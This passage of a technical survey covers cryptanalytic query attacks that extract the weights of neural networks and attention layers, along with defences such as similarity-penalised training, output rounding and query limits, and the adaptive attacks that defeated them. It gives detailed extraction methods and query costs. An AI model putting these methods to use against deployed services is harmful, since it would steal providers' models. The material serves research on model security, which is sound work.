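$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha} = \frac{4 - 1}{5 - 4} = 3.$$

The two tokens differ by $(1, 0)$ and the last token is $(0, 1)$, so their scores differ by $W_{12}$. The ratio is therefore $e^{W_{12}}$, and $W_{12} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

Once $v$ is known, the attacker can calculate the single-token outputs, and each entry of $W$ takes one more query. The total is $d^2 + d$ queries, one for each unknown number. If the relevant entry of $v$ is zero, the two single-token outputs are equal and the ratio is undefined. The attacker then adds a coordinate where $v$ is not zero and obtains the sum of two entries of $W$, one of which is already known. The attacker cannot recover $W$ only when $v$ is zero everywhere, because the head then always outputs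 zero.

Bhattamishra and colleagues find it surprising that an attention layer is so much easier to extract than a ReLU network with one hidden layer, since both have one matrix, one vector and one nonlinear step. A likely reason is that a two-token query isolates a single sigmoid, whereas every query to a ReLU layer mixes the contributions of many neurons.

### Low rank, noise and yes-or-no answers

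In practice $K$ and $Q$ have far fewer rows than columns, for example 128 rows and 4,096 columns. The rank $r$ of $W$ is then at most 128, so the attacker can use fewer queries. The attacker chooses random vectors $a$ and $b$ and queries the tokens $a + b$ and $b$ to obtain $a^\top W b$. With a number of such measurements proportional to $rd$, the attacker can find $W$ with high probability by taking, among all matrices that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of singular values. In this example $d^2$ is about 16.8 million and $rd$ is about 520,000, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor on $rd$.

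Errors in the output matter most when one token gets nearly all the attention weight. Measuring a weight of 0.5 as 0.5005 changes the recovered score difference by 0.002, but measuring 0.999 as 0.9995 changes it by 0.69. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore shrink the tokens so that the weights stay between about 0.38 and 0.62. The attacker must know a bound $B$ on the size of $W$, and the non-zero entries of $v$ must have magnitude at least some $\mu$. The attacker can then recover $W$ to within a total error of $\epsilon$ with about $d^2$ queries if the output error is at most of order $\mu\epsilon / (B^2 d)$, so wider models require more precise outputs.

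The attack can even work if the oracle reveals only whether $f(X)$ is positive. Labels on single tokens give the direction of $v$, so in the example the attacker learns that $v_1$ is four times $v_2$. The attacker then queries the tokens $(-1/a, a)$ and $(0, a)$ for different $a > 0$. Their scores differ by $-W_{12}$ for every $a$, so the first token's weight $\alpha$ stays fixed while the output, up to a positive factor, is

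$$a - \frac{4\alpha}{a}.$$

This changes sign once, at $a = 1$, which the attacker finds by repeated halving. So $\alpha = 1/4$, the ratio of the weights is $1/3 = e^{-W_{12}}$, and $W_{12}$ is again $\ln 3$. The theorem requires every entry of $v$ to be clearly different from zero. Its query bound grows roughly as $d^3$, because the attacker estimates $v$ by averaging over random tokens. Searching for the boundary directly, as other label-only attacks do, would presumably need far fewer queries.

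### Adding a feed-forward layer

Bhattamishra and colleagues extend the method to a one-layer transformer, in which a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases processes the head's output. Two kinds of query separate the parts:

- With a single token, attention does nothing, so the attacker is querying the ReLU network alone.
- Reversing the sign of every token leaves the scores unchanged, since each score multiplies two tokens, but reverses the weighted average. Because $\max(z, 0) - \max(-z, 0) = z$, the difference $f(X) - f(-X)$ is the output of an attention head with no ReLUs after it.

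Recovering $W$ with the second kind of query takes twice the usual number of queries. For the ReLU part, the attacker needs a separate extraction method. Milli and colleagues' method requires linearly independent weight vectors, which is impossible when there are more hidden neurons than inputs, as there normally are in transformers. A Qwen block that Shi and Fu attacked, for instance, has 1,024 inputs and 3,072 hidden neurons. Daniely and Granot's algorithm has milder conditions but does not directly apply to networks without biases, and Bhattamishra and colleagues only conjecture that one could adapt it.

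Biases would also complicate the sign reversal, since $\max(z + b, 0) - \max(-z + b, 0)$ is generally not linear in $z$.

### Separating several heads

With several heads, each output is a sum of the heads' contributions, so the attacker can no longer read a weight from a ratio. If two heads have the same $W$, they always assign the same weights, and only the sum of their vectors $v$ affects the output, so the attacker cannot determine the individual vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues concluded that recovering multi-head attention requires additional assumptions. They proved that heads operating in mutually perpendicular subspaces are identifiable, but their recovery method also requires the attacker to know those subspaces.

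Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary. They merge heads with the same $W$ by adding their vectors $v$, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. They proved that two layers have the same outputs exactly when their remaining heads are the same, apart from order, and that outputs on three-token sequences are enough to determine whether they are. Heads with exactly equal $W$ should be rare in a trained model, so the ambiguity is minor.

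Their algorithm separates the heads by repeating a token. The attacker chooses vectors $u$ and $q$ and submits $q + u$ followed by $m$ copies of $q$. Subtracting the output for $q$ alone leaves

$$R(m) = \sum_h \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h}, \qquad r_h = e^{u^\top W_h q}, \qquad c_h = u \cdot v_h.$$

Each head's contribution falls at its own rate as $m$ grows. For $H$ heads, $2H$ values of $R$ determine all the terms. Suppose that a layer with two heads gives $R(1) = 5$, $R(2) = 3.5$, $R(3) = 2.7$ and $R(4) = 2.2$. The only fraction of the right form that fits is

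$$R(m) = \frac{12m + 18}{m^2 + 3m + 2} = \frac{6}{m + 1} + \frac{6}{m + 2}.$$

So $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 2$, which gives $u^\top W_1 q = 0$ and $u^\top W_2 q = \ln 2$. Dividing each numerator by its $r_h$ gives $c_1 = 6$ and $c_2 = 3$.

The attacker repeats this for many pairs $(u, q)$ but does not know which numbers in different lists belong to the same head. Suppose $u_1$ gives the scores 0 and 0.7, and $u_2$ gives 0.4 and 1.0. To match them, the attacker also queries $u_1 + u_2$, where each head's score is the sum of its scores for $u_1$ and $u_2$. The result is 0.4 and 1.7 if 0 and 0.4 belong to the same head, or 1.0 and 1.1 if 0 and 1.0 do. After matching all the lists, the attacker solves linear equations for every $W_h$ and $v_h$.

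With exact arithmetic and random choices of $u$ and $q$, the algorithm succeeds with probability one. It takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, about four per parameter, each a sequence of at most $2H + 1$ tokens. The algorithm also works with only an upper bound on the number of heads, and low rank again reduces the number of queries, to the order of $Hrd$. Choosing the inputs helps greatly. For an algorithm that learns softmax attention from random examples, Kim and Kim list a running time of $(dN)^{O(H^3)}$, and that algorithm yields only approximate predictions.

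They also recover a functionally equivalent copy of a one-layer transformer with several heads and a bias-free ReLU network, even if that network has more hidden neurons than inputs. The attack finishes after finitely many queries with probability one, but the number of queries has no upper limit. Their experiments cover only attention.

### How the multi-head algorithm performed

Kim and Kim tested the algorithm on heads with random weights, with 100 targets of each size. When the oracle returned 180 digits, the algorithm recovered all the heads in every run with an error below $10^{-100}$. The largest targets had eight heads and vectors of length 128, for a total of 132,096 parameters. Each of these took 524,273 queries.

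Rounding the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers made the attack fail on much smaller targets, even though the attacker still calculated with 180 digits. The table gives the number of targets, out of 100, for which the algorithm recovered all heads with an error below 0.01. For the last column, the attacker queried all single-token outputs directly instead of calculating most of them from the recovered vectors $v_h$.

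| Vector length | Heads | Parameters | Original algorithm | All single tokens queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 1 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 288 | 0 | 0 |

In a separate test with small artificial errors, the parameter error was proportional to the output error. The median ratio of parameter error to output error was about 7 million for two heads with vectors of length 3, and $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ for four heads with vectors of length 4.

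Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable. Two heads with almost equal $W$ and opposite $v$ nearly cancel, so their combined output is close to zero whatever $W$ is. Kim and Kim use this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a fixed amplification factor for all models. But the proof uses specially chosen heads, and a different algorithm might tolerate rounding better on typical ones.

An attacker can also learn less from yes-or-no answers when there are several heads. If $d = 1$ and two heads have opposite values of $v$, the sign of the output reveals only which head has the larger $W$. For general multi-head layers, Kim and Kim's label-only method requires that the vectors $v_h$ not sum to zero and that the attacker know several bounds on the target in advance.

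### What a complete transformer adds

**Tokens.** A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up each token's vector in a table of learned weights. An attacker therefore cannot submit $q + u$ or a token vector that has been shrunk or had its sign reversed, and may not know the vectors at all. Neither attention attack covers this case. For a single head, an attacker could still measure score differences between pairs of vocabulary tokens, because the ratio in the two-token example does not require knowing the vectors. However, the attacker could not recover $W$ from these differences without the table.

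Both attacks also ignore positional information, which language models use to distinguish copies of the same token. With it included, Kim and Kim's repeated tokens would no longer be identical. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) extends the study of identifiability to positional information but does not show how to recover the weights from queries.

**Normalisation.** Transformers usually rescale each vector to a standard size before attention and before each feed-forward block. This undoes the shrinking that protects the single-head attack against noise. An attacker with direct access to one head could submit vectors that already have the standard size, but the multi-head algorithm also needs sums of vectors, and these sums usually have a different size. The two attention attacks leave normalisation out. Hasan and Vassilev attack feed-forward blocks through second derivatives.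 They show that normalisation adds its own curvature, which their method does not separate from the block's, so they query the block after the normalisation step.

**Residual connections.** A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. This does not hinder an attack on a single block, because an attacker who chose the input can subtract it. Hasan and Vassilev also prove that the connection leaves the second derivatives unchanged. It would also cancel in Kim and Kim's calculation if the attacker queries all the single-token outputs directly, because the two outputs being subtracted have the same last token. Inside a deep model, the attacker knows neither the block's input nor its output, so none of these results help.

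**Stacked blocks.** Attacks on deep ReLU networks rely on linear regions, which softmax and normalisation do not preserve. Attention in a second block also combines the first block's outputs from many positions. The theorems on attention cover only one layer. The attack by Shi and Fu covered all 1,152 inputs and outputs of a Gemma block with a median error of 0.49%, but only with the block in isolation. They note that an attacker would have to deal with attention, residual connections and all preceding blocks to reach it through a complete model.

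The last layer is easier to extract. Shi and Fu recount that in 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used an API to recover the final projection matrix of production language models, up to a change of basis. Their method works because that layer is linear. Each vector of logits is the matrix multiplied by a much shorter hidden vector, so all the logit vectors lie in a low-dimensional space, which reveals the matrix's columns up to a change of basis. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and the attacker sees their outputs only in that unknown basis, so the same calculation cannot recover them.

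## Defences and the attacks that answered them

In their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues named three promising defences: detecting the attack, adding noise to the computation, and returning only the label. They wrote that any of these would easily break their attack. Attacks that need only the label have since defeated the third. Keeping the network's design secret has not worked well either. Liu and colleagues recovered the layout of convolutional networks along with the weights, and Asselineau and colleagues identified secret activation functions.

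Two other defences, one that changes how the network is trained and one that rounds its outputs, have been tested in more detail. Both stopped the original 2020 attack but were much weaker against an attacker who adapted to them.

### Training neurons to resemble each other

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented what they describe as the first defence designed against cryptanalytic extraction. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

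$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2.$$

Here $w_i$ contains the incoming weights of neuron $i$, $P$ is a set of pairs of neurons in the same layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer of eight neurons has 28 pairs, and $P$ can contain all of them or a random selection. The formula in *Train to Defend* sums over only neighbouring pairs, although the count in its text includes every pair. Since an attacker has to recover the first layer before the second, Kurian and Aysu suggest that protecting the first layer may be enough. The defence adds no overhead after training.

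They reason that neurons with similar weights switch on and off together. If neurons with weights $a$ and $b$ and outgoing weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ both switch between the attacker's two measurements, the gradient changes by

$$c_1 a + c_2 b,$$

which is generally not a multiple of either weight vector. The attacker then gets a blend of two signatures and can't separate them.

Kurian and Aysu illustrate this with two identical neurons, but that case does not support the argument. If $a = b$, the blend is $(c_1 + c_2)a$, which gives the correct signature. The attacker would recover one neuron instead of two, and the copy would still compute the same function. The blend is misleading only if the neurons differ but switch together.

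Kurian and Aysu trained protected versions of 13 networks that Foerster and colleagues' attack could extract in 14 minutes to four hours. The same attack did not extract any of the protected versions within 48 hours. For the seven networks that classify digits, accuracy changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. Some of that change is probably ordinary variation between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why a penalty of this kind would improve a classifier.

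They also calculated how often a random input falls between the critical surfaces of two neurons, where one is active and the other is not. For the least similar pair in the first layer of a $784\text{-}16^{(8)}\text{-}1$ classifier, the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. This probability is a poor measure of security, because an attacker searches directly for critical points on the surfaces and doesn't need random inputs to fall between them.

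Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence does not improve theoretical security and that the attack remains polynomial. They report that the attack program sorts the measured signatures into groups until it has one per neuron, but fails on a protected network because it keeps finding too few groups.

### Why similar neurons need not switch together

Haojie Wu and colleagues followed up this symptom in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They first worked out when two neurons switch during the same measurement. Suppose the attacker is at a critical point $x$ of one first-layer neuron and steps a distance $\varepsilon$ in both directions along $\delta$. A second neuron, with value $z_j(x)$ and weights $w_j$, also switches only if

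$$|z_j(x)| < \varepsilon\,|w_j \cdot \delta|.$$

A small enough step avoids this unless $x$ happens to lie on both critical surfaces. Take two neurons with five inputs and nearly parallel weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
a &= x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + 4x_4 + 6x_5 - 6,\\
b &= x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + 4x_4 + 5x_5 - 6.
\end{aligned}$$

The angle between the two weight vectors is about 5 degrees. At the input $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, $a$ is zero and $b$ is $-1$. A step along $x_5$ changes $b$ by five times the step's length, so the step would have to be longer than 0.2 to switch both neurons, but the attack normally uses steps of around $10^{-5}$.

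Wu and colleagues checked this on six protected digit classifiers that Kurian and Aysu had released. They ran the usual search for critical points, tried 1,571 directions at each one, and used the true weights to see which neurons switched. They made about 1.6 million measurements at each step size, and found that the attacker had been measuring clean signatures. At the three step sizes of $10^{-4.5}$ or shorter, two first-layer neurons never switched together. With steps of $10^{-3}$ they did in all six networks, but in at most 3.4% of measurements.

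### Fitting one scale to all the weights

The failure came from the rule that decides whether two signatures belong to the same neuron. Each measured signature has its own unknown scale, so the original rule divides each one by its entry at a shared position and counts how many entries then agree, including the one at that position. According to Wu and colleagues, ten agreeing entries out of 784 are enough, and the minimum for very short vectors is four. The rule does not measure how much the remaining entries differ.

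In the example, suppose the attacker measures the first neuron as $p = (1, 2, 2, 4, 6)$ and the second, with a scale of $-2$, as $q = (-2, -4, -4, -8, -10)$. Dividing each by its first entry gives

$$(1, 2, 2, 4, 6) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1, 2, 2, 4, 5).$$

The first four entries agree, so the old rule merges the two neurons.

The replacement, called SimBreak, looks for the single factor $\mu$ that best turns $q$ into $p$ across all the entries they share. Least squares gives

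$$\mu = \frac{p \cdot q}{q \cdot q} = \frac{-110}{200} = -0.55, \qquad p - \mu q = (-0.1, -0.2, -0.2, -0.4, 0.5).$$

This remainder is 9% as long as $p$. Two measurements of the same neuron would leave almost no remainder. For instance, $(3, 6, 6, 12, 18)$ fits $p$ exactly with $\mu = 1/3$. The ratio of the remainder's length to the length of $p$ equals the sine of the angle between the two vectors, so the test also works before the attacker knows any signs.

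A second test applies the same factor to the biases, because two neurons can have parallel weights but different biases. Suppose one measurement has weights $p$ and bias $-6$, and another has weights $2p$ and bias $-20$. Scaling the second by $\mu = 1/2$ makes the weights match, but its bias becomes $-10$ instead of $-6$, so the attacker treats the measurements as coming from different neurons.

The old rule does so much damage because it treats every connected chain of matches as one neuron, so a single false match can join two groups. In protected networks with two hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, Wu and colleagues counted 83, 337, 12,338 and 50,074 false matches, respectively, involving every first-layer neuron. They found none in the unprotected versions.

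The penalty's effect on the digit classifiers is surprising, because $\lambda$ was as low as $10^{-9}$. One possible explanation is that some pixels at the edge of the image are black in every training example. Training for classification then doesn't change the weights on those pixels, so even a tiny penalty can draw them together, and ten such weights would be enough to make the old rule fail. The networks trained on random data, which have no such pixels, needed a $\lambda$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-1}$.

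The new rule raised recovery of first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% on all six classifiers, with no change to the protected networks. The largest relative error was $2^{-22.27}$ (about $2 \times 10^{-7}$). The attack used about 27 critical points for the smallest network and 200 for the largest.

Wu and colleagues recovered only the first-layer signatures, not the signs or the later layers, so they did not produce a complete copy. Similar weights can make signs harder to find, because a change to the input that affects one neuron affects neurons with similar weights almost as much. These networks have 784 inputs and at most 64 first-layer neurons, so an attacker should still be able to separate the neurons, though rounding errors will matter more. If the defender has protected only the first layer, the remaining layers are ordinary ones. Full extraction therefore seems likely to be possible,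 but it has not been demonstrated.

Strengthening the penalty would not obviously make the defence work. Neurons that differ enough to be useful to the network also have distinct signatures. If the penalty makes them identical, the attacker can merge them without harm, and the defender has in effect trained a smaller network.

### Rounding the outputs

The 2020 attack measures slopes over tiny steps, so a provider could try to hide the small output changes it needs by rounding. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course project at MIT, studied an oracle that calculates in full precision but returns

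$$f_r(x) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{s}\right), \qquad s = 2^{1-N}.$$

The number $N$ sets the precision. At $N = 32$, the rounding step $s$ is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$, which is too small for an ordinary user to notice.

The two-neuron network from the 2020 attack shows the effect of rounding. On the line $x_2 = 0$, its output between $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_1 = 2$ is $6x_1 + 3.5$. If the oracle rounds to the nearest 0.1, it returns 4.7 at both $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_1 = 0.201$, which gives an estimated slope of 0. At $x_1 = 0.208$ and $x_1 = 0.2085$ it returns 4.7 and 4.8, which gives an estimated slope of 200. With steps this short, the estimate is always either 0 or far larger than the true slope of 6.

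A long step gives an accurate estimate of the slope. At $x_1 = -0.27$ and $x_1 = 1.72$ the oracle returns 1.9 and 13.8, so the estimate is $11.9/1.99 \approx 5.98$. Rounding shifts each output by at most $s/2$, so over an interval of length $L$ the slope is wrong by at most $s/L$. But the interval must not cross a critical point, which limits $L$ to 2.5 here.

Noman and colleagues built an attack on this principle:

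1. Around an input, lengthen the interval until the outputs at its ends differ by about 64 rounding steps, which keeps the error in the slope below roughly 1.5%.
2. Compare the output at the midpoint with the average of the two ends. If they disagree by too much, the interval has probably crossed a critical point, so shorten it.
3. Measure the gradient in this way at many inputs along random lines, and subtract the gradients of neighbouring inputs. If one neuron has switched between them, the difference is a multiple of its weights.
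4. Group the differences by direction, search for the signs, and fit the output layer by least squares.

The table gives the number of successful runs. The 2020 attack had nine runs on three small architectures, and eight of them succeeded without rounding. The long-interval attack had six runs, three on a 20-10-1 network and three on a 40-20-1 network.

| $N$ | Rounding step | Average relative change in output | 2020 attack | Long intervals |
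|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | $10^{-3}$ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The long-interval attack thus stops working between $N = 18$ and $N = 16$. On an 80-40-1 network, it used 9 million queries at $N = 20$, but failed at $N = 16$ even with 31.5 million. Coarser rounding requires longer intervals, which eventually no longer fit inside a linear region.

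In these runs, however, a copy counted as a success if its average error was less than half the average size of the output, which is a generous threshold. The best copies at $N = 32$ had a relative error of about $10^{-4}$, and the copy of the 80-40-1 network was off by 12%. Without rounding, the 2020 attack had extracted an 80-40-20-1 network to within $10^{-12}$ using about 370,000 queries, a twentieth of the 7.7 million used here. So even the finest rounding makes the copies much less accurate, though it does not keep the weights secret.

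Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding at $N = 8$ is safe, with a moderate drawback for users, but one of their results counts against this. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers (10-15-15-1), the attack produced copies with errors of 11% to 12% at $N = 32$, $N = 16$ and $N = 8$, and failed only at $N = 4$. Because the error hardly changed with the rounding, something else must have limited the attack in that run. The safe precision probably depends on the size of a network's linear regions.

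They also tried rounding the stored weights instead of the outputs. The 2020 attack still worked at 16 bits and failed only at around 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, and if it calculates in full precision, the attacker recovers the rounded weights.

### Noise, restricted inputs and query limits

Random noise would also hide small output changes, but an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the attacker measures slopes over intervals of length 1, a single measurement is off by about 0.0014. Reducing this error to $10^{-6}$ takes two million repetitions, or four million queries, for one slope, and a gradient with 784 inputs would take three billion queries. Noise can therefore make exact extraction require very many queries while leaving a rough copy feasible. The provider could add the same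 noise whenever an input recurs, but the attacker could then average over slightly different inputs in the same linear region. Rounding randomly up or down has much the same weakness, as Noman and colleagues point out.

A service can also defend itself by restricting the inputs it accepts. If an image service accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel, neighbouring inputs are 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, several hundred times the step an attack normally uses. Measuring over long intervals would help here too, but the allowed range limits their length. The attacker doesn't need to recover neurons separately if they never switch within that range, because they are linear on every input the service accepts. It is an open question how well an attack adapted to such inputs would work.

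A provider can slow these attacks by limiting queries. At 10,000 queries a day per account, the 2020 attack on a 784-128-1 network would take 300 days, and the end-to-end attack on an eight-layer digit classifier would take about 80 years. With a thousand accounts, an attacker could finish the longer attack in about a month. The provider could also look for suspicious traffic, since these attacks use long series of inputs that lie along straight lines or very close together. Neither measure protects a model that runs on the attacker's own device.

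### Low precision and expansive layers

Calculating in low precision throughout a network introduces rounding errors inside it as well as in its final output. Between 1 and 2, 16-bit floating-point numbers are as far apart as the outputs of an oracle with $N = 11$, which is already below the point where the long-interval attack on one-hidden-layer networks failed. At 16 bits, every method that Abad and colleagues tried failed on trained networks, although with random weights the best one still got within about 7 degrees of the true direction.

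At 32 bits, the results for long intervals conflict. Long intervals worked for Noman and colleagues at $N = 24$, a comparable output precision, but made Abad and colleagues' estimates worse. Internal rounding may explain the difference, as may the way each team checked its intervals. Noman and colleagues compared the midpoint with the ends, while Abad and colleagues took a small extra step from the far end, and rounding obscures small steps.

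Low-precision arithmetic is the defence with the best evidence behind it, and many models already use it for speed. Label-only attacks face the same obstacle, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* lists sufficiently precise arithmetic among its standard assumptions. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected the number of bits an attack needs to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. That is a mild requirement in theory, but an attacker who uses more bits in their own calculations still cannot make the oracle's answers more precise.

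The form of arithmetic matters as well as the number of digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies protocols that hide the model from the user and the user's input from the model's owner. These protocols often use fixed-point numbers that wrap around when they get too large, as an odometer goes from 99999 to 00000. The wraparound makes the output jump even if the activation function is smooth. An attacker can look for these jumps much as other attacks look for bends, and the paper uses them to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activations at much lower precision than earlier attacks needed.

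Zhang and colleagues also weaken the case for relying on an expansive architecture. They extracted expansive networks with smooth, unbounded activations by combining measurements from several points to make up for the missing degrees of freedom. Qaiss and colleagues had cited expansion, along with 16-bit arithmetic, as a reason the polynomial-time attacks did not apply to their convolutional models. The argument from 16-bit arithmetic seems more likely to remain valid.

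### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, so running an existing attack against a new defence is only the first test. The program ran for 48 hours on Kurian and Aysu's networks without success. This could have been because the outputs no longer revealed the weights, or because one step of the program mishandled good measurements. The running time does not show which, and a longer time limit would not have helped.

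A defender has the true weights and can therefore test whether a protected network still leaks them. The defender can search the network for critical points, measure the signatures, and compare them with the neurons' real weights. If they match, the information has leaked, even if no existing program can yet put it together. Wu and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they checked which neurons switched, and Kurian and Aysu could have run it before publishing.

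Noman and colleagues went further and designed an attack against the defence they were studying. Even so, the threshold they found between 16 and 18 bits is specific to their attack, and a better one might lower it. Only a proof could rule out every efficient attack. The hardness theorem for networks with a hidden pseudorandom function provides one, but nobody has a comparable proof for noise, rounding or similar weights in an ordinary classifier.

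## How the attacks compare and how far they are from production models

The attacks differ in what the oracle returns, the kind of network, and how much help the attacker had. The table lists some of the largest and deepest targets. Parameter counts include biases, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack | Oracle returns | Network | Parameters | Queries | Time | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
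| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | raw output | 784-128-1 | 100,609 | 3 million | under 1 hour | yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | raw output | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,151 | 230,000 | – | yes |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024 | raw output | $3072\text{-}256^{(8)}\text{-}10$ | 1.25 million | – | 32 minutes on 256 cores (projected) | no, signs only |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | raw output | $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ | 6,793 | 296 million | 1 h 47 min | yes |
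| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | raw output | $3072\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}10$ | 25,178 | 933 million | 19 h 31 min | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | raw output | convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2,572 | 164 million | 42 hours | no, two layers only |
| Kim and Kim, 2026 | raw output, 180 digits | one attention layer, eight heads | 132,096 | 524,273 | – | yes, for that layer |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | label | 25120-4-1 | 100,489 | 107 million | several hours at most | yes |
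| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025 | label | $3072\text{-}256^{(3)}\text{-}64\text{-}10$ | 935,370 | – | about 25 hours on 256 cores (partly estimated) | no |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026 | label | up to six hidden layers of 16 neurons | about 14,000 | 5.3 billion for dual points | – | yes |

None of the complete runs used a network that was both deep and wide. The eight-layer networks that Liu and colleagues copied had eight neurons in each hidden layer. In both experiments on deep networks with 256 neurons per layer, the researchers supplied weights that a real attacker would have had to find.

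All the attacks on deep networks recover layers in order from the input, so errors in one layer carry over into the next. In Liu and colleagues' failed run on a $784\text{-}16^{(8)}\text{-}1$ network, coverage was 99% for the fourth hidden layer, 88% for the fifth and sixth, and 28% for the seventh, where the attack stopped.

In all of the attacks, the attacker can also submit any vector of real numbers to an oracle that computes precisely. Attacks that use raw outputs are usually limited by precision. For multi-head attention, even 64-bit outputs were too coarse to recover a layer with 96 parameters. Attacks that use labels are more often limited by the number of queries, since finding a single dual point can take hundreds of thousands of them.

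### Why the number of parameters is misleading

The end-to-end run on the $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$ digit classifier used $2^{27.44}$ queries for the signatures and $2^{26.77}$ for the signs, about 296 million in total. That is 44,000 queries per parameter, but the average hides a large difference between layers:

| Part of the network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
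| First hidden layer | 6,280 | 22.8 million | 3,600 |
| Other seven hidden layers | 504 | 273.7 million | 543,000 |
| Output layer | 9 | no extra queries | 0 |

The first hidden layer contains 92% of the parameters and took 8% of the queries. Most of the queries for a layer go to measuring critical points. Each measurement takes a number of queries proportional to the number of network inputs, however few weights the layer has, and the attack needs new measurements at every layer. In the second hidden layer of both networks that Liu and colleagues copied, recovering the signatures works out at about eight queries per input for each of 3,000 critical points.

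A large input adds many parameters that are easy to recover, which helps explain why extracting the much larger 784-128-1 network took only a hundredth of the queries.

Hidden width and depth are better guides to difficulty. Recovering more neurons requires more critical points, and a smaller share of the points is usable in deeper layers. Width also increases the computation. When Liu and colleagues attacked the fourth hidden layer using the true weights of the earlier layers, doubling the width from 8 to 16 raised the number of queries by a third but increased the time from 11 minutes to 40.

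### A language model as a yardstick

Qaiss and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, as an example of how much larger modern models are than the targets of extraction research. Multiplying its size by the query rates above gives very different totals:

| Rate taken from | Queries per parameter | Total for GPT-3 | Time at a million queries a second |
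|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 30 | $5 \times 10^{12}$ | 2 months |
| $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$, average | 44,000 | $8 \times 10^{15}$ | 240 years |
| $784\text{-}8^{(8)}\text{-}1$, later hidden layers | 543,000 | $10^{17}$ | 3,000 years |

None of these totals is a usable estimate. Calculating them requires assuming that the resources an attack needs are proportional to the number of parameters, which is false even for the small networks. It also requires assuming that the attack would work with enough queries, but no attack in the table can extract a complete transformer, and extra queries do not remove the rounding errors that stopped the 16-neuron run at its seventh layer.

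It would be just as wrong to treat 3,000 years as a safety margin, because a better method can abruptly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Duan and Tang, for example, cut the signature queries for a second hidden layer by a factor of about 1,000. With exact arithmetic, extracting an attention layer takes only about four queries per parameter.

Shi and Fu studied an open-weight Qwen model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights. A single feed-forward block of that model has 48 times as many hidden neurons as the whole eight-layer digit classifier.

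### Rounded, sampled and metered answers

Large language models tend to compute in 16-bit floating point, according to Qaiss and colleagues. In the format they studied, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008. If a neuron's running sum of weighted inputs is 8 and the attacker's change to the input raises the next term from 0 to 0.003, the new sum is rounded back to 8 and the change is lost. Because this rounding happens inside the network, the attacker would not see the change even if the service returned its output in full.

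The query attacks depend on changes far smaller than that. Noman and colleagues put the tolerance in the 2020 attack's test for critical points at about $10^{-8}$.

Many language-model services return only text, which the model generates by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. An attacker could estimate these probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting how often each token comes first. After $n$ repetitions, the estimate of a probability near one half is typically off by $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so an accuracy of $10^{-8}$ takes $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ repetitions for a single output. If the service always returns the most likely token instead, the attacker has a label oracle and would need a label-only attack.

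Attacking a production model would also be slower. The times for the eight-layer digit classifier imply about 46,000 queries a second, which a tiny network on the researchers' own computer can handle. At 1,000 queries a second, still a lot for one customer of a remote service, the same run would take three and a half days.

Whether theft is worthwhile depends on the price per query. Copying this classifier would cost \$296,000 at a dollar per thousand queries, or \$296 at a dollar per million. Training a similar one from public digit images costs almost nothing. Extraction makes more sense when the attacker can't get the training data, or wants the weights of a particular model to prepare another attack on it.

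### In principle and in practice

Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their attack applies in principle to arbitrarily deep and wide networks. The field's history partly supports this, since researchers have overcome most of the limits of the 2020 attack, at least for small networks. Cryptographers have good reason to take a polynomial-time attack seriously before anyone can run it at full size, because the constant factors in its running time tend to shrink and computers get faster.

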